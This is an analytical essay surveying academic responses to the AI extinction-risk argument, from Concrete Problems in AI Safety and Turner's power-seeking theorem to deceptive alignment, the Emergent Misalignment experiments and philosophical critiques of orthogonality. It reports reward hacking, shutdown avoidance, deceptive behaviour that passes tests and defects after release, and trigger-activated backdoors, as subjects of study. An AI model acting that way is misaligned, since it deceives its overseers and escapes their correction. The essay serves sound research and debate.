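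They had also asked for evidence, and some signatories offered it. Dawn Song pointed to evaluations in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly attributed the change in the debate to a year of leaps in AI's autonomy, hacking skill and usefulness in AI research. An engineer who in 2022 could not see AGI coming from current progress now has much more evidence to consider. Most of it concerns what AI systems can do, which is P1. Much less of it bears on whether developers can give them the right objectives, which is the subject of P3 and of most of the objections in Gates's interviews.

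*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That contrasts sharply with the 42 percent in Field's survey who thought AGI too distant to worry about. But people can want a slower pace because they fear for jobs, or expect criminals to misuse the technology, without accepting that AI systems will seek power. These later surveys also did not revisit the replies that Gates heard most often. The security breaches by AI models that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 count against the claim, made in 2022, that testing and safeguards would catch such behaviour in time, even though people had switched off some of the guardrails.

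## Machine learning conferences: how the argument was rewritten as research

Machine learning researchers argue mostly in papers, where reviewers expect a definition, a proof or an experiment. Between 2016 and 2025, four papers put parts of the AI risk argument into that form. They include premises that could be stated in the field's own terms and omit some of the others.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

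The earliest of the four, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), avoids superintelligence almost entirely. It discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, later wrote texts that Gates and Burns used in their reading test.

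The authors illustrate five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its developers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
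- Safe exploration: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean on a factory floor, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

A researcher could start on any of these problems without a view about AGI. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each, such as building a speech recogniser that detects when background noise has made it unreliable. This work does not depend on P1, the premise that kept many of Gates's participants from taking the rest seriously.

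"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about human extinction, and it doesn't explain how failures like those of its example cleaning robot could cause it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They placed MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and contrasted that community's more philosophical work with their own study of practical problems. They still expected their research to help against long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

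The paper leaves out the step about power. It comes closest in a proposal to penalise influence, under which the robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One way to measure influence is "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has less of it than an agent with the key. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the measure works badly. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as a single bit of empowerment, and an agent penalised for having options might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper treats influence as something that makes accidents worse, and gives no general reason for the robot to want it, which instrumental convergence would supply.

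The word "accident" also covers more than Carlsmith's "misalignment". Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently believes a region is short of electricity. Carlsmith would call that incompetence, as with the trading system that misjudges a share price. Work on preventing such failures could therefore make no difference to P3.

The list of problems lasted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to introduce accidental harms. This shows that the vocabulary spread among people who write about AI safety, but not that machine learning researchers accepted the larger argument. Even the vocabulary had not spread very far, since most of Field's respondents barely knew the term "scalable oversight".

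### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) took up the step that *Concrete Problems* had left out. Some well-known researchers had suggested that people feared power-seeking machines only because they imagined machines to be like people. Turner's team set out to show that the structure of an agent's situation could lead it to seek power, even without human-like instincts.

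They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The model has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

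POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is the weight it gives to each later step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single step's reward.

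Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or enter a corridor that leads to room A and room B. Off, room A and room B are end states, so the robot stays in whichever one it reaches. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two draws. Entering the corridor therefore counts as seeking power in the paper's sense, even though the robot gets no reward for power itself.

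Now suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and hand out the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |

Staying on is optimal in four out of six cases. With 100 rooms, it would be optimal in 100 out of every 101 cases.

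The theorem generalises this table. It covers every way of shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states. If the long-run outcomes of one action include a copy of the long-run outcomes of another, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller. Being switched off is a single outcome with no way out, so an agent that maximises its average reward over time will tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues applied the result to the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. Most reward functions have nothing to do with the score, but they still favour not being eaten at once, because Pac-Man can reach thousands of outcomes while alive and only the "game over" screen once dead. The 2021 result guaranteed only "at least half". In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters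 for the original paper's toy example, and suggested that for Pac-Man the exceptions might be one in a million.

In a field that respects proofs, the 2021 theorem supported the shutdown warrant better than Bostrom's prose did. It also has limits, most of which the team stated. It covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. The team did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else, so the theorem falls well short of establishing P5. In one environment they constructed, gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

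The theorem's most important limit is that "most" counts every row of the table once, while developers do not choose rows at random. A developer who wants the robot to accept being switched off will try to pick one of the last two rows. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it might still be hard to find one without bad incentives. That reply restates P3, which the theorem does not prove.

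Turner later criticised his own result in a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". Among other objections, he argued that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, reinforcing some behaviour and weakening other behaviour. Nothing in that process, he argued, implies that the trained system will have reward as a goal. If he is right, a list of reward functions is not a list of the goals that trained systems might have.

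He also attacked the inference from "most possible systems are like this" to "training will probably produce one". The essay mainly argues against a claim of that form about systems that deceive their developers, using a counterexample from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. When a network is trained on a limited set of four-digit sums, almost every function that fits those sums gives wrong answers on the rest. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and learn nothing general. In practice, networks do learn to add, because training is much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, and a count doesn't reflect that.

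The proof is about optimal agents and remains correct. Turner objects to using it as a forecast, and he was not optimistic about every kind of AI. When a commenter asked about training systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he doubted that it would lead to disaster by default. Philosophers still discuss the theorem, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that it does not establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the AI risk argument needs.

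### Where the wrong goal would come from

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite Turner's theorem but spend most of the paper explaining how ordinary training could produce a system with the wrong goals, which the theorem leaves open. They complain that most earlier writing, including Bostrom's and Carlsmith's, relies on abstract concepts without connecting them to modern machine learning. So they assume that developers will build AGI much as OpenAI built ChatGPT, by training a large network to predict data and then fine-tuning it with human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people rate highly.

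Their account starts from reward hacking, one of the five problems of 2016. In an earlier experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grab the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. A more capable system might also have what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to apply general knowledge to its own circumstances, including what its supervisors check. Such a system could behave well wherever people were likely to look. Penalising the bad behaviour they caught would then partly teach it to misbehave more subtly.

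Next they separated two kinds of failure that *Concrete Problems* had treated together under distributional shift. The first is incompetence in a new setting, as when a robot ruins an office with factory chemicals. The second appeared in an experiment where an agent learned to collect keys and open boxes in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers put it in a world with plenty of keys, it skilfully collected far more than it could use, because collecting keys had become its goal. Greater skill would reduce the first kind of failure but could make the second worse, since the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

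This bears on the most common engineering reply in Gates's interviews, that designers would choose the right objective. Ngo and colleagues described two ways a harmful goal could arise even if the reward were correct. A system might learn to pursue the means by which reward is delivered, such as the number a supervisor records. It might also learn a goal that is correlated with reward across many tasks. For example, many tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake.

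Ngo and colleagues also had an answer for people who relied on testing. Suppose developers reward a system for one thing while it has come to plan for another. If it looks only one step ahead, it acts on its own goal, scores badly, and training corrects it. If it looks further ahead and knows it is in training, it does what the developers want, so training has nothing to correct. After release it can act on its own goal. They call this deceptive alignment, and it is the part of the paper furthest from anything they could observe. They tested GPT-4 on related abilities, and it correctly answered 85 percent of questions about things like its own architecture and training. It also identified without error which news articles were too recent to be in its original training data. These results show that a model had some of the knowledge deception would need, but not that it used that knowledge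 to protect a goal, and they called it an open question how far existing systems plan towards internal goals.

The paper also tries to justify a more general premise that many machine learning researchers didn't seem to share, that reasoning about systems nobody has built can be worthwhile. A short note near the beginning accepts that such reasoning calls for caution, then argues that researchers can't verify what neural networks will do, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that progress may be too fast to wait for clean evidence. The main text leaves out Carlsmith's date and probabilities. It relies instead on a judgement about the burden of proof, that deploying power-seeking AGI would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody can predict how it would gain power.

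The claim became more modest as the paper moved towards publication. Ngo first posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the Effective Altruism Forum, as an introduction that "translates" earlier arguments for people who know machine learning. He wrote there that, without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human perspective. In the September 2023 version, Ngo and colleagues wrote that AGIs "could learn to" pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The published abstract keeps "could", describes the subject as the technical difficulty of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems", and does not mention extinction.

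The word "could" is enough to justify a research programme, and a reviewer can accept it while thinking P3 has a 5 percent chance of being true. The earlier wording, "will likely", was closer to what the AI risk argument requires.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* had a mixed reception. A mocking forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, reported that ICML had rejected the paper, and called the beliefs behind it "science fiction-inspired religious myths about a robot apocalypse". The thread is hostile, so it is a poor guide to what the reviewers thought. ICLR, a leading conference, later accepted the paper as a poster, the usual format for papers there. To accept it, reviewers had to consider the argument a fit subject for research, but they did not have to believe its conclusion. In a 2024 essay, Turner rejects arguments of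 this kind altogether, on the grounds that they make very specific claims about the inside of future AI systems from tiny amounts of evidence.

### An experiment in place of a premise

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) has evidence of the kind that Gates's participants had asked for. It tests whether training a model to do one narrow bad thing can change its behaviour much more widely. Ngo and colleagues had argued that goals might spread in this way, but their main example was a harmless one, in which a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in English began following them in French too.

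Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on about 6,000 coding exchanges. In each exchange, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The data contained nothing about humanity, AI or power. The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set, the rate was about 6 percent. In some answers the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored.

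As a comparison, the team trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers, so the code alone was not the cause. Something about giving it to an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It seemed normal on the general questions unless they also included the trigger, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger could have missed the problem.

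*Nature* published a later version in January 2026, which reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. An engineer who distrusts arguments about imaginary superintelligences can repeat this experiment and be surprised by it without having read Bostrom. It establishes that training can give a model broad and harmful tendencies that nobody put in the training data, and P3 depends partly on this. Before 2025, a speaker had to argue for that claim or hope the audience would assume it.

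The experiment gives less support to the rest of P3. Betley's team chose the bad data deliberately, whereas under P3 developers find it hard to build a safe system even when they are trying to. The security-class result could even encourage an optimist, since a small change in context removed most of the problem. The model also said in answer to questions that AI should rule, but the experiment did not test whether it would try to. It had no resources to acquire and no long plan to carry out, so its answers are weak evidence for P4 and none for P5. The security breaches of summer 2026 come closer to P4, but they do not show that the systems were seeking power.

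GPT-4o's answers revealed its bad intentions to anyone who asked, but the system that Ngo and colleagues feared would hide its intentions until after release. A much more capable model could therefore pass every behavioural test whether it was safe or deceptive. A sceptic can fairly object that a hypothesis is no longer empirical if it predicts good behaviour in every test. A worried researcher can reply that this is exactly why passing the tests should not reassure anybody. Experiments on weaker models can show that each ingredient of deception exists, and researchers can train a model to combine them on purpose, but people still disagree about whether ordinary training would combine them in a system smarter than its testers.

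## Academic philosophers: do the terms keep one meaning?

Much of academic philosophers' work concerns cases that have never occurred, so they seldom dismiss an argument for lack of experimental evidence. They ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the important words keep the same meaning throughout. Several philosophers who have tested the AI risk argument this way think it fails. Others, including Bostrom, helped build it.

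### Good's argument in numbered premises

The superintelligence part of the argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

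Few academics took much notice of the idea of a singularity. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the discussion went on mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off, and he thought this a shame. He believed people could speculate with some rigour if they numbered their premises, because then "one can see just what opponents need to deny".

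Chalmers used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
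- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only without what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

He defended the premises separately. For the equivalence premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise depends on whether the method that yields AI is easy to improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can usually be improved.

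Amplification is Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers told his opponents that this thesis was probably the best part of his argument to attack.

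He also expected objections to the word "intelligence", since many people doubt that it names a single measurable thing, so he restated the argument without it. The new version needs only an ability that improves itself, perhaps skill at programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. The second rises with the first, so explosive growth in the first would mean explosive growth in the second.

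The conclusion is only that superintelligence will come, not that it will be catastrophic. Chalmers did not try to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, and thought this would depend heavily on what the machines valued. But he did get philosophers to take up the subject, and in a later paper, also called *The Singularity*, he answered a symposium of 26 contributions on his article.

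### One word with two meanings

To argue that superintelligence is dangerous, a speaker needs a premise about goals, usually orthogonality. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard argument with two premises. The first, which they called the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

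Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Logicians call this equivocation. An easy-to-spot textbook case is that a feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true in a different sense of "light", which is how they lead to a false conclusion.

In the singularity claim, "intelligence" means general intelligence. Müller and Cannon took this sense from Bostrom, who defined superintelligence as a mind far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a goal someone else has supplied. Müller and Cannon assess the four possible combinations of these meanings as follows.

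| Premise | If intelligence is general | If intelligence is instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control | True | Doubtful, because a system that only pursues a given goal may never look beyond its task |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | Doubtful, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them | True |

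The two true readings are in different columns. One describes machines that can do everything people can do, and the other describes only a machine's ability to pursue a fixed goal. Together, they don't establish what goals a generally intelligent machine could have, and the conclusion depends on that.

Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in its general sense throughout. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, reject them and change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, and a machine that outperforms humans in every domain should be able to do the same. They thought defending the orthogonality thesis against this objection would require substantial new arguments.

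Now suppose intelligence is instrumental throughout. A chess program plays better than any human but knows nothing about the world outside the board. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon pointed out that, to realise this, the computer has to consider its situation outside the game. They compared a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. An AI that threatens humanity has to think like the general. But if it can notice that being switched off would stop it winning, why can't it also ask whether winning matters?

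Müller and Cannon illustrated this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo. The standard argument requires the machine to be able to think that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Apparently the argument also requires the machine to be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They saw no reason why a machine capable of the first two thoughts would be incapable of the third.

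Müller and Cannon considered two extra assumptions that might justify it. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. The other is that the machine could discover that its goal is wrong and still not be motivated to change it. Both are old and disputed positions in moral philosophy. Müller and Cannon complained that nobody who made the argument had stated and defended the first, and they thought the second would need considerable defense too. In effect, they had found an unstated premise that people in AI safety take so much for granted that they hardly recognize it as one.

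### "We do not seem to have that"

Müller and Cannon then shared the paper on LessWrong, an internet forum founded by Yudkowsky where many people accept the AI risk argument. In their post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, they asked readers to find what they had missed.

One commenter objected to the first premise. He thought hardly anybody in AI safety believes that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control. They believe that it could be, and that the chance is too high. The paper's side replied that this was important and that the argument might then be structured differently.

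Later in the thread, a commenter challenged others to present a sound argument, or at least a valid one whose premises had decent support, and concluded, "Oddly, we do not seem to have that." Another replied that valid arguments with plausible premises did exist, and that anyone who hadn't found them had not looked hard or charitably enough. This second commenter did not present one, but suggested arguing the opposite case to see what could be learned. Carlsmith's report, which came out the same year, would have been a better answer than anything in the thread. Its premises rely on the definition of APS systems instead of the word "intelligence", and that definition stays the same from P1 to P6.

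People also seemed to be discussing different questions. Müller and Cannon asked whether a particular argument works, and they repeatedly said that they did not deny the risk. To a philosopher, when an argument fails, its conclusion is still as likely as the other evidence makes it. They also warned that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage without being superintelligent. Many readers still thought they were trying to reassure people. One reader noticed the mismatch and remarked that the paper mostly addressed whether the argument was logically sound, rather than whether anybody should worry.

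In the strongest reply in the thread, a commenter wrote that orthogonality means an agent can consider certain propositions without being moved by them, not that it is unable to consider them. On this view, the Go machine could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, and even pass an ethics examination, and still play to win. Another commenter, who believed in objective moral truths, accepted orthogonality for the same reason, since a machine could know that making paperclips is wrong and still make them.

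The mathematician Olle Häggström worked this reply out more fully. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all reasoning serves some goal or other. Imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. (He allowed for exceptions. A stronger AI might offer it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, heaped as high as a mountain, in return for changing its goal.)

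Häggström thought the AI would reform itself only if three things were true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute all three parts. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom had pointed out that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have good moral reasons to turn human brains into something that feels more of it.

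This reply does remove the equivocation. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and that skill can include stepping outside the frame whenever doing so helps. There is some evidence for the reply. The version of GPT-4o that Betley's team trained on flawed code had learned from the same human writing as the original, including moral arguments, and it still gave dangerous advice. Knowing about ethics did not guarantee good behaviour, though whether a language model has goals in the relevant sense is a separate question.

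The reply assumes, however, that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. When a biologist asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that another goal was worthier, he answered that a machine which did so had never been a paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, since it presupposes that machines can have stable final goals. Several LessWrong commenters doubted that machines would have such goals by default, and one thought it would be hard to keep a system's goals stable while it improves itself. But unstable goals would help Müller and Cannon only if they drifted towards ethics, and humans who reflect at length do not all drift the same way. As examples, one commenter mentioned Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's last theorem, and a Buddhist seeking nirvana.

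The repaired argument also has a weaker conclusion. Häggström reasoned that the Tall Order might be false, so the probability of catastrophe is above zero and there is a risk. That is valid, but many things carry a risk above zero. His own estimate was about 10 percent over a century, based on reasons he gave in a book, not on these two premises. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar criticism. It argued that people in AI safety defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely, which would be another equivocation, this time on "can".

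### Thorstad on the speed of the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad attacked amplification, as Chalmers had suggested an opponent should, and left goals aside. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubted that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

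He began with how much growth the hypothesis requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Rapid growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

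Thorstad gave several reasons to expect AI to level off too. Good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process runs only ten times faster. Heat and the size of atoms limit how far chips can improve. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

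Bostrom had written the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the machine's intelligence, O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and R is recalcitrance, the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If R falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², where k is a constant, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear.

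So the outcome depends on recalcitrance. Bostrom supported the view that recalcitrance falls by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort had grown. The research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that recalcitrance had been rising.

Thorstad had a similar complaint about Chalmers, who supported proportionality by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing much. Thorstad objected that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also objected that the argument switches between intelligence and the ability to design things, an ambiguity like the one Müller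 and Cannon found. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but they did not invent the computer.

The best reply is already in Chalmers's paper. An explosion requires proportionality to hold for only one kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers suggested a hundred as an example. He also thought that a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects if it came with a large gain in speed. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips does not rule this out. But a hundred generations is a long chain. If each had a 99 percent chance of doing as well as the last, independently of the others, there would be about a 37 percent chance that all of them did. AI systems now do useful work in AI research, so Good's loop has begun, but Thorstad doubts that each cycle will yield as much as the one before.

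Much of the disagreement concerns the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and by "extraordinary" he means improbable before anyone has looked at the evidence. A reader who didn't find the explosion improbable to start with has no reason to accept that burden. Chalmers put a burden on both sides, asking opponents to say where the loop breaks and proponents to show that it doesn't. Thorstad's wording later became milder. An earlier version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported".

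Thorstad's target is also narrower than the AI risk argument, since nothing in Carlsmith's P1 to P6 requires an intelligence explosion. Thorstad commended Carlsmith and others for trying to do without one, but thought this left them with more to prove. If powerful AI emerges slowly, people and rival systems have time to react. If it has ordinary powers such as hacking, money and influence, they must explain how those would be enough to disempower humanity, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not end it. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. Researchers' forecasts have since moved closer, which weakens the last objection, but the other two remain serious objections to P5.

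### What would a machine with random desires do?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow examines instrumental convergence by asking whether we should expect a superintelligent agent, Sia, to pursue goals such as survival and resources when we don't know what she wants.

Gallow first separated the claim that resources would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Bostrom had conflated the two. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he would probably fail. People defend the first claim, which is easy to defend, and then rely on the second to predict what Sia will do. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, amassing resources would delay the milk.

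He then gave Bostrom a generous starting point. He set aside doubts about whether machines will have desires at all, and the suggestion that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to desire to do that task. Both are close to what machine learning researchers had said in interviews and surveys. He assumed that Sia's desires are random. Every complete way the world could go gets a score for how well it satisfies her, all the scores have the same expected value, and knowing some scores doesn't help you predict the others. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected score.

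On these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. When there are three or more, though, some are more likely than others to be her first choice, and Gallow found three tendencies.

Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average of many random scores, and averages tend to fall in the middle, so a gamble is less often the best option. She also leans towards keeping her desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between A and B, or change them so that she will certainly choose A. Keeping them gives her the better of two scores, while changing them gives her only one. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she does better by keeping her desires two-thirds of the time. For much the same reason, she leans towards acts that allow more choices later.

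The last tendency resembles the power-seeking theorem of Turner's team, but Gallow warned against reading it as a drive to survive. If Sia must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if she lives, offers her the same choice again, she is more likely to play roulette because it leads to more choices. He also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He concluded that instrumental convergence contains some truth but gives, at best, weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

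When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, one reader argued that most agents with random desires would start by acquiring technology and resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow answered that two of the tendencies he described conflict in this case. Such plans open up more choices, which counts in their favour, but they are less predictable, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

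The reader then found what looks like the draft's weakest point. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, and nine of them begin with acquiring a tool. Even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, the best of the ten will begin with acquiring the tool nine times out of ten. People who talk about instrumental convergence care about that first step, and we can infer little about it from a tie between whole plans.

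The reader also proposed a case in which neither of Gallow's two effects applies. Nothing is uncertain, and the tool adds no new options but makes each later action ten times as powerful. The reader thought most agents would still take the tool. Under Gallow's assumptions, the odds of taking it are only even, because taking it and declining it lead to equal numbers of outcomes with random scores. Most agents would take it if similar outcomes got similar scores, as they do for anyone who likes a room at 21 degrees and doesn't mind it at 20.9. An agent like that can usually reach a better outcome if it can change the world more.

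So this reply works only if Gallow was wrong to treat the scores as unrelated, and two other commenters thought he was. Real desires do have that kind of pattern, which makes his results about resources less reassuring than they look. Gallow fairly asked what distribution of desires his critics would use instead. One commenter thought that any distribution would be arbitrary except the one training produces, and that nobody has shown that one to be dangerous. Gallow similarly concluded that people would learn more about the dangers of AI from careful empirical work than from armchair reasoning.

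### Critics inside the field

Later papers have examined parts of the same thesis. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin examined the claim that resources and survival "promote" an agent's goals. Putting up an umbrella, for example, promotes the goal of staying dry only if the umbrella has no holes. Sharadin argued that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the main kinds philosophers offer supports the conclusion that such agents would be dangerous.

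Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disputed the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had largely upheld, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. A possible reply draws on Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which decides whether to change its goal while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that changing would lead to fewer of them. Philosophers could still dispute whether choosing to change would be irrational or merely surprising.

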